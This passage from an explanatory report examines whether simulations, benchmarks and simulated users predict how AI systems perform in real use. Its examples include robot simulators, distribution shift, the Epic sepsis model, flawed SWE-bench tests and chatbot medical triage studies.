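The first term is the ordinary simulated success rate, and the second corrects it by the average error in the pairs. The estimate is right on average no matter how inaccurate the simulator is, as long as the pairs and the extra simulations are drawn at random from the same mix of situations.

For example, suppose a robot succeeds in 99 percent of 5,000 extra simulations. In 100 pairs, it succeeds 99 times in simulation and 95 times in reality, and the one job that failed in simulation also failed in reality. The estimate is:

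0.99 + (0.95 − 0.99) = 0.95

The real trials alone would have given 95 percent as well. The simulations only make the estimate more precise. Four pairs have a difference of −1 and the other 96 have a difference of 0, so the variance of the differences is 0.04 − 0.04² = 0.0384. The variance of each estimate is:

With simulation: 0.0384 / 100 + (0.99 × 0.01) / 5,000 = 0.000386

Real trials alone: (0.95 × 0.05) / 100 = 0.000475

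Using the simulator lowers the variance by about 19 percent, so the owner would need about 123 real trials to get the same precision without it.

Even this modest saving requires the simulator to fail on the right job. If the job that failed in simulation had succeeded in reality, five pairs would have a difference of −1 and one would have a difference of +1. The estimate would still be 95 percent, but its variance would be 23 percent higher than with the real trials alone. In general:

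Var(Y − f) = Var(Y) + Var(f) − 2 × Cov(Y, f)

Unless the covariance is more than half the variance of the simulated results, the simulator adds more noise than it removes.

A simulator can't help much more than this when the robot succeeds at 99 percent of simulated jobs and 95 percent of real ones. The robot fails one in 100 jobs in simulation, so the simulator can predict at most one of the five real failures. If the robot never failed in simulation, even a million simulated runs wouldn't make the estimate of the real success rate more precise.

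The researchers tested SureSim on a robot arm that had to pick up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and put each one on a plate or in a box. They gave partial credit for grasping an object without placing it correctly. Each estimate used 60 pairs of real and simulated results. To make the results in each pair match more closely, the researchers used the same random seed in both environments and averaged the simulated results over 20 slightly different starting positions.

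One policy, trained only on picking up a tomato, scored 25 percent on average in reality. The correlation between its paired real and simulated scores was about 0.7, and SureSim reduced the number of real trials needed by just over 25 percent. A version of π0 averaged 83 percent, with a correlation of 0.59, and SureSim reduced the number of real trials by just over 20 percent. Increasing the number of simulations from 5,000 to as many as 50,000 brought little further benefit, because the remaining uncertainty came from the 60 pairs.

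When the researchers left out π0's most difficult starting position, its average real score rose to 98.3 percent and SureSim stopped helping. The correlation between paired real and simulated scores fell to −0.05, and the differences between them varied twice as much as the real scores. This was a single experiment, but there is reason to expect the same problem with any robot that almost always succeeds, because it leaves few failures for a simulator to predict. Simulation may therefore save the fewest real trials for the robots closest to being ready.

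The owner could try to save more trials by weighting the simulator's results according to their measured correlation with real results. This older technique, called control variates, sometimes produced narrower intervals in the researchers' tests, but its intervals missed the true value more often than they should have, especially with many simulations.

A 25 percent reduction in real trials is valuable when an owner needs a few hundred of them, but much less useful for rare, dangerous failures. Even if the same reduction applied, showing that a robot causes at most one injury per million jobs would still take 2.25 million real jobs instead of three million.

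### Certified bounds

SureSim corrects an average over many trials. A more ambitious goal is to bound the error for every situation the robot might encounter. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, take a step toward this with a small wheeled robot called a TurtleBot. They start with a simple mathematical model f, which predicts the robot's next state from its current state x and a command u. They compare it with a detailed simulator whose results are partly random. For each part of the state, such as position or direction, they look for a function γ that satisfies:

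|average simulated next state − f(x, u)| ≤ γ(x, u)

To find γ, they choose closely spaced states, run the simulator 1,000 times for each state and command, and fit a function that lies above all the differences they observe. They add one margin for random variation in the simulator and another for states between the ones they chose. They then design a controller that should still work if the model is wrong by as much as γ. This controller never hit an obstacle in 1,000 simulated runs, while a controller from their earlier method, which ignored the randomness, had 44 collisions.

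The result has a 95.95 percent guarantee, but this applies only to the robot's average path. If the robot aims for the middle of a gap and strays equally often to either side, its average path is safe even if many runs end in a collision. The proof also limits the probability of error for only one state and command at a time. A whole run involves many of them, so the guarantee for the run may be weaker than 95.95 percent.

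The method assumes that the randomness has a limited variance and that a small change in the state has a limited effect on what happens next. That is reasonable for a robot driving across a floor, but less so for a gripper, which can miss an object if its position changes by a few millimeters. The calculations also become much harder for more complex robots. Even for the TurtleBot, whose state has only three variables, collecting the data took about 8.7 hours.

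The bound covers only the difference between the mathematical model and the simulator. Sangeerth and colleagues assume that the simulator is close to reality, and leave using real-world data to measure the gap for future work. The certificate therefore applies to the real robot only if that assumption holds.

### Learned world models

Many recent projects replace the physics simulator with a learned world model, a neural network that generates video. The network takes a camera image and the robot's next action and generates the images that should follow. The control policy responds to those images with another action, and the cycle repeats. Often a vision-language model then classifies the video as a success or failure.

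This spares engineers modeling every object by hand, but the video isn't guaranteed to obey the laws of physics. The network may show a robot lifting an object that a real robot would have missed. *PlayWorld* (2026) calls this hallucinated success and describes how it can produce large errors in the predicted success rate.

Success rates in simulation nevertheless correlate strongly with those on physical robots. *PlayWorld* reports a correlation of 0.88. *WoVR+* (2026) reports 0.97 across six combinations of task and policy, each tested 120 times in simulation and 120 times on a physical robot. *RoboWorld* (Jeon and Ye, 2026) reports 0.989.

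*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 for six policies with 90 trials each, but this test was easier because the world model received the policy's whole sequence of actions, so the policy never had to respond to the generated images. The actions can also reveal the result, since a robot that drops an object often goes back for it.

As with physics simulators, a world model's success rates can correlate highly with real ones and still be wrong. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that predicted rates don't always match real ones but are useful for ranking policies. Both world models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made the tasks too easy, although the comparison used only five real trials for each task and policy. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) also found slightly higher scores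 in its world model than in reality. The starting positions in that comparison came from the same distribution as the model's training data, which probably made accurate prediction easier.

The errors may be different for very good robots. *PrimeSim* (2026) tested two world models on eight policies that succeeded between 29 and 85 percent of the time in LIBERO, the physics simulator from the first example. One world model's estimates differed from LIBERO's success rates by 2.8 points on average. The other's had a correlation of 0.91 with LIBERO's rates but were 12 to 18 points too low for the three best policies. Because LIBERO is also a simulator, these results don't show how accurate either model is about the real world.

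An average error of 2.8 percentage points would be excellent for a policy that succeeds half the time, but it is almost three times the failure rate of one that succeeds 99 percent of the time. Errors by the automated judge can also be a problem at this level. If it marks 2 percent of successes as failures, a perfect robot will score 98 percent.

*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that these correlations depend on which policies the researchers tested. A world model tuned on familiar policies may misjudge a new one that gets into unfamiliar situations or exploits a flaw in the generated video. The owner of a new robot therefore can't rely on a correlation of 0.98 measured on six other robots, and has to run at least some paired trials with the new one.

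## What happens when real situations differ from the tested ones?

Paired trials can correct a simulator's errors only in the situations they cover. The forecast can still be wrong if reality contains other situations, or the same ones in different proportions. This problem, called distribution shift, would remain even if the simulator were perfect.

Suppose the warehouse simulator is exact for every job it contains, and the robot fails at 1 percent of them. But 2 percent of real jobs involve items in loose netting, which the simulator lacks, and the robot fails at half of those. Its real failure rate is:

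0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 50% = 1.98%

The staff expected 100 failed jobs a day and get 198. Situations left out of a test raise the failure rate proportionally more when the test score is near perfect. With the same netting, a robot that failed at 10 percent of simulated jobs would fail at 10.8 percent of real ones.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Statisticians classify shifts by what changes and what stays the same. Let x be what the system observes and y the correct answer. The probability of seeing a particular pair can be written in two ways:

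P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

In a covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y | x) does not. For example, the warehouse starts selling more soft bags, but the right way to pick up a bag stays the same.

In a label shift, the frequency of each class, P(y), changes, but the distribution of inputs within each class, P(x | y), does not. Say the warehouse has a camera that correctly identifies 99 percent of damaged items and 99 percent of intact ones. If one item in ten is damaged, the camera flags 108 of every 1,000 items, and 99 of those, or 92 percent, are damaged. If better packaging reduces the damage to one item in 1,000, the camera flags 1,098 of every 100,000 items, and only 99 of those, or 9 percent, are damaged. The camera is 99 percent accurate in both cases, but in the second the staff will soon ignore its flags because most are wrong.

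In a concept shift, P(y | x) changes. Suppose the warehouse used to reject dented cans and now sells them at a discount. The robot sees the same cans in the same proportions, but it mishandles every dented one because the correct answer has changed.

Real shifts often combine these types, but the distinction matters because an owner can correct for some covariate and label shifts with existing test results, while a concept shift requires new results.

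### High scores for the wrong reasons

A system can pass a test by relying on a clue that is missing or misleading in real use. Machine learning researchers call this shortcut learning. Suppose every fragile item in the simulator is made of glass and has a red label. One robot learns to grip glass gently, and another learns to grip anything with a red label gently. Both succeed at 99 percent of simulated jobs. When a supplier leaves the labels off glass bottles in deployment, only the second robot grips them too hard and breaks them.

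Running more simulated jobs of the same kind would not distinguish the two robots, because the glass and the labels always appear together in them. D'Amour and colleagues (2020) call this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the usual test but follow different rules.

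In one experiment, researchers trained several models to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random numbers used in training. The models performed about equally well on photographs from familiar types of camera, but their results varied more on a type that was missing from the training data. A clinic with the unfamiliar camera couldn't have used the scores from familiar cameras to choose among the models.

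### Robots in altered scenes

A robot can score well on some benchmarks by repeating the movements it learned in training. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks in one such benchmark, LIBERO, are almost identical to its training tasks. The instructions, objects and rule for success are the same, and the starting positions differ only slightly.

Zhou and colleagues tested three models on altered versions of standard tasks that the models complete more than 90 percent of the time. In one group of tasks, moving the objects reduced the success rate to zero for OpenVLA and π0 and to 38 percent for π0.5. Another test used a task in which the robot had to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When the researchers replaced the instruction with random letters, the robot did the task anyway. When they replaced the bottle with alphabet soup, it picked up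 the soup, and when they removed the bottle, it grasped at the empty spot.

A robot that has memorized positions may be adequate in a factory where every part arrives in the same place, but it would be useless in a warehouse where people restock the shelves by hand. A buyer could not learn this difference from the robot's LIBERO score.

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten models with seven kinds of change, one at a time. Here are the success rates of four of them:

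| Model | Standard tasks | Camera moved | Robot starts in another pose | Lighting changed | Background changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 85.8% | 92.4% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 59.1% | 80.0% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 79.6% | 78.5% |
| π0-fast | 85.5% | 66.4% | 24.8% | 73.0% | 67.7% |

All of these trials were run in a simulator, so the losses come from the changed situations, not from inaccurate simulated physics. The standard scores were a poor guide to which model would handle the changes well. π0-fast had the third-lowest standard score of the ten but did best when the camera was moved. A version of OpenVLA-OFT without a camera on the robot's wrist scored 95.3 percent on the standard tasks, almost as high as the version with one, but succeeded only 16.8 percent of the time when the other camera was moved.

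A model can appear robust to reworded instructions because it largely ignores them, as Fei and colleagues found with OpenVLA-OFT. Rewording hurt the models they tested less than most other changes did. To check whether this reflected an understanding of language, they gave OpenVLA-OFT no instruction at all, and its success rate in one group of tasks barely changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the robot usually went for the original object.

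Newer models do better. The altered tasks that ABot-M0 attempted in the first example come from LIBERO-Plus, which has 10,030 of them. Across all the groups, *RoboSeed* reports that ABot-M0 succeeded at 96.75 percent of standard tasks and 80.03 percent of altered ones, without additional training. On the altered tasks, other models reached 85.1 percent in *StellaVLA* (2026), 86.7 percent in *ZimaBlue* (2026) and 87.8 percent in *ΔWAM* (2026). *Leap-VLA* (2026) reports an overall figure of 69.6 percent for OpenVLA-OFT and 69.2 percent for its own model.

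Changes in lighting and background are now a minor problem for the better models. ABot-M0 succeeded about 95 percent of the time with changed lighting and 94 percent with a changed background, but only 66 percent when the camera moved and 61 percent when the robot started in another pose. The *ZimaBlue* model works well from new starting poses, but it and the *ΔWAM* model still fail about 40 percent of the time when the camera moves. *StellaVLA* gives the robot a demonstration to follow. This helped with most changes but improved success by only 0.1 points when objects moved, because the positions in the demonstration no longer matched the scene.

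Failure rates have also remained several times higher than on the standard tasks. The changes multiply OpenVLA-OFT's failure rate by about ten, ABot-M0's by six and the *ΔWAM* model's by almost seven. A 1 percent failure rate wouldn't necessarily rise by a similar factor, but these figures give little reason to expect it to stay near 1 percent.

Developers can fix a weakness they know about. In *ZimaBlue*, training the model on altered scenes raised its success rate with a moved camera from 58.1 to 95.4 percent. But that training made those camera positions familiar, so the higher score doesn't show how the model would handle a change missing from the new training data.

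The size of a change also matters. LIBERO-Plus has five levels of difficulty, and the *Leap-VLA* model's success rate fell from 80.4 percent at the easiest to 53.3 percent at the hardest. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with 22 faults that a working robot might develop, such as blurred images, delayed commands and missing joint readings, at three levels of severity. The models' success rates fell from 79–97 percent to 40–63 percent.

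Two of the models, GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA, each succeeded in 95 percent of the undisturbed trials, but in 57.4 and 49.7 percent, respectively, of the trials with disturbances. AVA-VLA almost always failed when the instruction contained distracting text, even at the mildest level. Warehouse operators who choose instructions from a fixed list could ignore that weakness, but a household robot that takes spoken requests might face such distractions every day.

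These averages don't predict how well a robot will perform in deployment. Chen and colleagues gave every disturbance equal weight, but a real camera is badly blurred less often than a benchmark's. The results are more useful for identifying changes a robot can't tolerate, so that the owner can prevent them (by bolting down the camera, for instance) or train the robot for them.

### A sepsis model in other hospitals

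Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. Epic Systems, an American medical records company, sells a model that calculates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis several times an hour. Researchers usually evaluate such models by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect scores an AUC of 1.

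Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes an independent check, published in 2021, that found an AUC of 0.63. The researchers used records from 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019, about 7 percent of which involved sepsis, and excluded scores that came after a clinician had intervened. With a typical alert threshold, the model flagged 18 percent of stays but missed two thirds of the sepsis cases. Only 12 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

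Part of the discrepancy arose because Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently. Epic used billing codes to identify patients with sepsis and dated its onset to when a clinician responded, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to that of US health agencies. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition was not the one that matters to patients. Epic replied, as TechTarget reported, that in real time the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. That is about 7 percent of the patients with sepsis.

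A later study found signs of a shortcut. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports on 77,000 adult patients, whose scores the researchers compared at different stages of the stay:

| Scores included | Chance that a patient with sepsis scores higher than one without |
|---|---|
| The whole hospital stay | 87% |
| Only before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 62% |
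| Only before a doctor ordered a blood culture | 53% |

The researchers suspect the model was partly detecting the doctors' suspicions. Doctors order blood cultures and antibiotics when they think a patient may have sepsis, and these orders appear in the records the model uses. A test that includes scores from after these orders gives the model credit for this, but a warning is of little use to a doctor who is already treating the patient.

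Performance also varied between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies of the sepsis model and found an average AUC of 0.65. Among nine hospitals in one of the studies, the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The two hospitals with the lowest AUCs had the highest sepsis rates, at about 12 percent of patients.

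A pure label shift, in which hospitals differ only in how common sepsis is, cannot explain this pattern. It would change the share of alerts that are correct but not the AUC. Patients with sepsis or patients without it must have differed between hospitals, or the hospitals must have recorded and treated them differently. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model also did worse in hospitals with more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

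Epic released a new version in 2022 that hospitals can adjust using their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems, using data collected after the model had gone into service. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same sites. Epic's own tests had given 0.83 to 0.86, so this time they predicted performance in hospitals well. The AUC was only slightly lower when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, which suggests that the new version relies much less on the shortcut.

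The new version still needs local checks. To catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, one health system had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14 and another at 37. At those thresholds, between 13 and 26 percent of flagged patients had sepsis. All four health systems had adjusted the model to their own patients, so the study doesn't show how well the model works without that adjustment. The study also left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available, because the model's scores are unreliable then. These patients made up 30 percent of sepsis cases at one site.

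### An overconfident target detector

The hospitals could at least compare the model's scores with what happened to the patients. A US Air Force experiment, which Military Times dates to 2021, suggests that a system can fail to report low confidence in an unfamiliar situation, so an owner who lacks such records may not be able to rely on that warning.

In the Defense One article *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, Major General Daniel Simpson describes an experimental target-recognition program. The program first had to find a single surface-to-surface missile, which its sensor viewed at an angle. It then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. On this new data, the program was right about 25 percent of the time but reported 90 percent confidence. Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training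 data.

Simpson's figures are weak evidence of how large such errors usually are. Simpson gave them from memory in a talk, without saying how many trials there were, and the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once. The problem also came up in a test, before anyone relied on the program.

Overconfidence is a particular danger for a warehouse owner who wants the robot to hand over doubtful jobs. Suppose the robot hands over any job where its confidence is below 80 percent. In ordinary jobs, this could catch most failures. But if the robot reports 90 percent confidence in unfamiliar jobs that it will fail three times out of four, the rule catches none of those failures. The owner would need a separate check for unfamiliar situations, and would have to test that check on situations the robot had not seen in training.

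### When test scores do predict shifted performance

AI systems sometimes perform about as well in a new setting as they did in testing. Epic also sells a model that predicts which hospital patients will get worse. Patel and colleagues combined seven independent studies of it and found an average AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.80 in Epic's own tests, though the results varied between hospitals.

There is also good evidence that models with higher test scores usually perform better after a shift. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test images for two well-known image recognition benchmarks, following the original procedures as closely as they could. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. But the models ranked in almost the same order, and each extra point on the old test went with about 1.1 extra points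 on the new one. Tailoring models to the old test images would not easily explain this pattern on its own. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found similar relationships across many models and several kinds of shift. Their data included satellite images, as well as wildlife photographs from camera locations that were not in the training data. They converted each accuracy to a position on a bell curve, then plotted each model's performance on the familiar data against its performance on the shifted data. The models usually lay close to a straight line.

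Suppose a shift moves every model down by one standard deviation on that scale. A model with 90 percent accuracy falls to 61 percent, and one with 99 percent falls to 91 percent. The second model is still much better, so a buyer who chose it for its test score chose correctly, but its failure rate has risen from 1 percent to 9 percent.

An owner could use such a line to forecast accuracy in the new setting, but only after someone has found the line by testing other models there. Without those tests, the owner knows only that a better score is probably a good sign.

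In some settings, the relationship is weak or reversed. Miller and colleagues found only a weak relationship for tissue images from different hospitals and for some artificial distortions of photographs. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney and colleagues, 2023) reports real datasets where models with better test scores do worse after the shift. It argues that earlier studies could miss this because they compared too narrow a selection of models. *Accuracy on the Wrong Line* (Sanyal and colleagues, 2024) shows that the relationship can also reverse when the training data contains wrong labels and the model picks up irrelevant features.

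The robot results are mixed. Across the seven models in *LIBERO-MOR*, the correlation between success rates with and without disturbances is about 0.86, or 0.74 if the weakest model is left out. In *LIBERO-Plus*, the correlation between standard success and success with a moved camera is only about 0.5 across ten models. These figures are rough because there are so few models, but they suggest that a LIBERO score helps separate good models from bad ones and doesn't reliably identify the best of several good ones.

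### What reweighting cannot correct

An owner who knows how often each kind of job really comes up can reweight old test results to match, as in the example with the boxes and bags. The same calculation works for altered scenes. If the camera were out of place in one job in ten, the forecast success rate based on ABot-M0's results would be 0.9 × 96.75 + 0.1 × 65.67, or 93.6 percent.

This forecast assumes that the real camera moves about as far as the one in the benchmark. A category such as "camera moved" can include both a small nudge and a completely different view, and the *Leap-VLA* model's results show how much difficulty can matter. Reweighting by category corrects for changes in how common each category is, but not for changes in the situations within it. It also cannot correct for a concept shift, because the old trials were scored by the old rule.

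Situations that are rare in the test but common in real use cause another problem. Suppose 30 percent of real jobs involve bags, but only one of 1,000 simulated jobs did. Reweighting the results to match the real mix gives that one trial a weight of 300, so the forecast depends mostly on whether the robot dropped that bag. By a standard formula for weighted samples, the 1,000 trials are only about as informative as 11 trials drawn from the real mix.

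Reweighting can't account for a situation that never appears in the test, as happened with the wet crates, because the test gives no failure rate for it. The owner might leave out the netted items and reweight the rest, which assumes that the robot fails at netted items no more often than at other jobs. The forecast failure rate would stay at 1 percent, when the real rate is 1.98 percent.

The owner can still calculate how bad the result could be. If a share u of real jobs is of an untested kind, and the robot fails at a share f of the others, the real failure rate lies between:

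(1 − u) × f and (1 − u) × f + u

If 2 percent of real jobs are of untested kinds and the system fails on 1 percent of the familiar ones, its overall failure rate is between 0.98 percent, if it succeeds on every untested job, and 2.98 percent, if it fails on all of them. More simulated trials of the familiar jobs cannot narrow this range. To be sure that the real failure rate is below 1.1 percent, however the system performs on the untested jobs, the owner would have to show that those jobs make up no more than about one in 1,000.

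Warehouse records can help estimate, before a robot does any real work, what share of its jobs will be of a kind missing from the simulator. Suppose the owner sorts 10,000 past jobs into kinds and builds a simulation of every kind. Some kinds will still be missing because they never came up. The Good–Turing method estimates their share of future jobs by dividing the number of kinds that appear exactly once in the records by the total number of jobs recorded. If 150 kinds appear once, about 1.5 percent of future jobs will be of a kind the simulator lacks.

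This works only while future jobs come from the same mix as past ones. A new supplier could suddenly change the mix, and the robot might change it too, if staff start giving the robot jobs they would rather not do. Wong and colleagues raise a similar concern about the sepsis model. Its alerts may affect when doctors order tests and antibiotics, and those orders help determine which patients count as having sepsis.

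## Do benchmarks and simulated users predict how language models perform in use?

A robot benchmark usually tests the task it is named after, such as putting a bottle in a basket. Language model benchmarks are often named after a broader ability than the one they test. A set of exam questions is called a test of medical knowledge, and a set of old software bugs is called a test of programming ability. A score of 99 percent means that the model got 99 percent of those items right, but whoever deploys it is relying on the broader ability.

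Construct validity is how well a score measures the ability it is named after. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a systematic review of 445 papers on language model benchmarks, warns that a high score on a test with low construct validity may be irrelevant or even misleading. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, nearly all the benchmarks in the review had weaknesses in how their developers defined the ability, chose the tasks or analyzed the results.

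Researchers can check construct validity by comparing tests. Scores that are supposed to measure the same ability should agree (convergent validity), and scores that are supposed to measure different abilities should not agree too closely (discriminant validity). A programming benchmark would fail both checks if it ranked models in almost the same order as a test of how much public code they had memorized, and in a different order from other programming tests. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts these checks to 56 AI benchmarks.

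An AI agent's score also depends on its scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools and controls how it works through a task. The Decoder reports an analysis by the research organization Epoch AI in which changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on one programming benchmark by up to 11 percentage points and another model's by up to 15. A buyer who puts the same model in a different scaffold can't assume the published score still applies.

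### Faulty tests in two programming benchmarks

That benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, was for a time the standard test of programming agents. Its 500 tasks come from real problem reports in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code as it was before the fix, and writes a change. The change must pass tests hidden from the model, which check that the problem is gone and that everything else still works.

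OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having experts remove faulty tasks from an older set. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a new audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4 percent).

Many of the flawed tests require a detail that is not in the problem report. In one task, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. Other flawed tests check for work that the report doesn't describe. For example, one report describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests also cover two other bugs.

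The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4 percent of the benchmark, well above the 5 to 10 percent that Epoch AI had estimated. The audit did not cover 362 of the benchmark's tasks. A programmer who followed each report exactly might therefore score no more than about 84 percent. To score 99 percent, a model would have to pass at least 77 of the 82 flawed tasks, which would suggest that it had information about what the hidden tests required.

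Models have sometimes seen the fixes already, because the projects and their fixes are public and can end up in training data, a problem called contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the report did not explicitly ask for, and GPT-5.2 mentioned in its reasoning that a later version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models from different companies, and for some tasks each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the report.

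OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, while a separate review by software engineers found 249. OpenAI now estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

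Some of these faults make scores too low and others make them too high. The engineers thought the main problem with 9.4 percent of the tasks was that the tests covered too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. In the agents' review, the figure was 4.1 percent.

Even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 are sound. A model with an 80.3 percent pass rate passes about 587 tasks, so at least 56 of those must be broken. In those cases, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement, or a weak test may have let an incomplete fix through. The overall score doesn't distinguish these passes from real solutions.

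### Would the maintainers accept the code?

Code can also pass a fair test and still not be good enough to use. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI-written pull requests (PRs), or proposed code changes, as they would review real ones. The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and METR did not tell the reviewers whether a person or an AI had written them.

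The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68 percent of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by that figure, so a model with 34 percent of its changes approved would have an adjusted score of 50 percent.

Even after this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower than they did on the automated tests. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests were not good enough for the maintainers. Some were merely untidy or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke something else or didn't fix the reported problem.

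METR also checked whether the tests reject good changes by showing the maintainers some changes that had failed. These covered 27 problem reports, and the maintainers would have accepted a failed change for only one of them. The small sample may partly explain why this seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, which found unfair tests in most of the difficult tasks. With only 27 reports, the true share with an acceptable failed change could be as high as 19 percent. A change that fails an unfair test may also have other faults.

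The study probably understates what the agents could achieve in practice. They had one attempt each, while a human programmer usually gets comments and revises the work, and METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the style problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the results may not hold for current models. A team that automatically accepts everything that passes its tests will probably still accept some code that a maintainer would have sent back.

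### Chatbots as medical advisers

A programmer can read an agent's code before using it, but someone who asks a chatbot about a sudden headache is less able to judge the answer.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom written scenarios, each describing a patient with one of ten conditions. The participants had to choose the right level of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions behind their choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted health website.

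Bean and colleagues also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and ran a third version in which GPT-4o played the patient:

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People without a chatbot had 1.76 times the odds of naming a correct condition compared with people who had one, and the two groups did about equally well at choosing the level of care. A company that saw only the first row might have expected its chatbot to help.

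The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73 percent of conversations with users, compared with about 95 percent when they were given the whole scenario. One reason is that users left out necessary information, as they did in the first message of 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. The models also responded inconsistently. Two users described a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

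The other large loss came after the model had suggested a correct condition. The model suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34 percent were correct, and users had to choose among them. Their final lists were only slightly more accurate, with 39 percent of conditions correct.

Scores on exam questions did not predict these problems. The researchers picked 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model answered more than 80 percent of the questions on a condition correctly, while fewer than 20 percent of the people using it got the matching scenario right.

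The simulated patients came closer to the real result because they lost some of the information that people lose, but their success rate at naming conditions was still at least 26 percentage points higher than people's. Their scores were also a poor guide to which scenarios people would find difficult. Bean and colleagues fitted a line relating simulated patients' scores to people's scores across scenarios. A slope of 1 would mean a scenario ten points easier for simulated patients was also ten points easier for people. The slopes were 0.20 to 0.33 for the level of care and around zero or slightly negative for the conditions.

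Real people also varied much more than simulated patients. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the ten simulated patients either all chose the right level of care or all chose a wrong one. The extra conversations therefore added little information, as with repeated runs of one warehouse scenario.

The simulated patients came from one model and one prompt, so a better simulation might predict real users' results better. The participants were not really ill, and someone in pain might describe the symptoms more fully or less clearly. The models date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to do better on medical benchmarks, but don't know whether real users would benefit.

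Later studies have mostly tested newer systems without human users. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, in which it recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6 percent of clear emergencies and too urgent in 64.8 percent of cases suitable for home care. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) reports that in borderline cases the advice changed, mostly becoming less urgent, when friends or family in the scenario played down the symptoms. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) disputes the size of these errors, arguing that they partly reflect how the test posed its questions.

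Newer models are not always better at such tasks. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports overall accuracies of 42.0 percent for GPT-4o, 45.5 percent for GPT-5 and 42.9 percent for GPT-5.4, though each model recognized all 28 emergencies.

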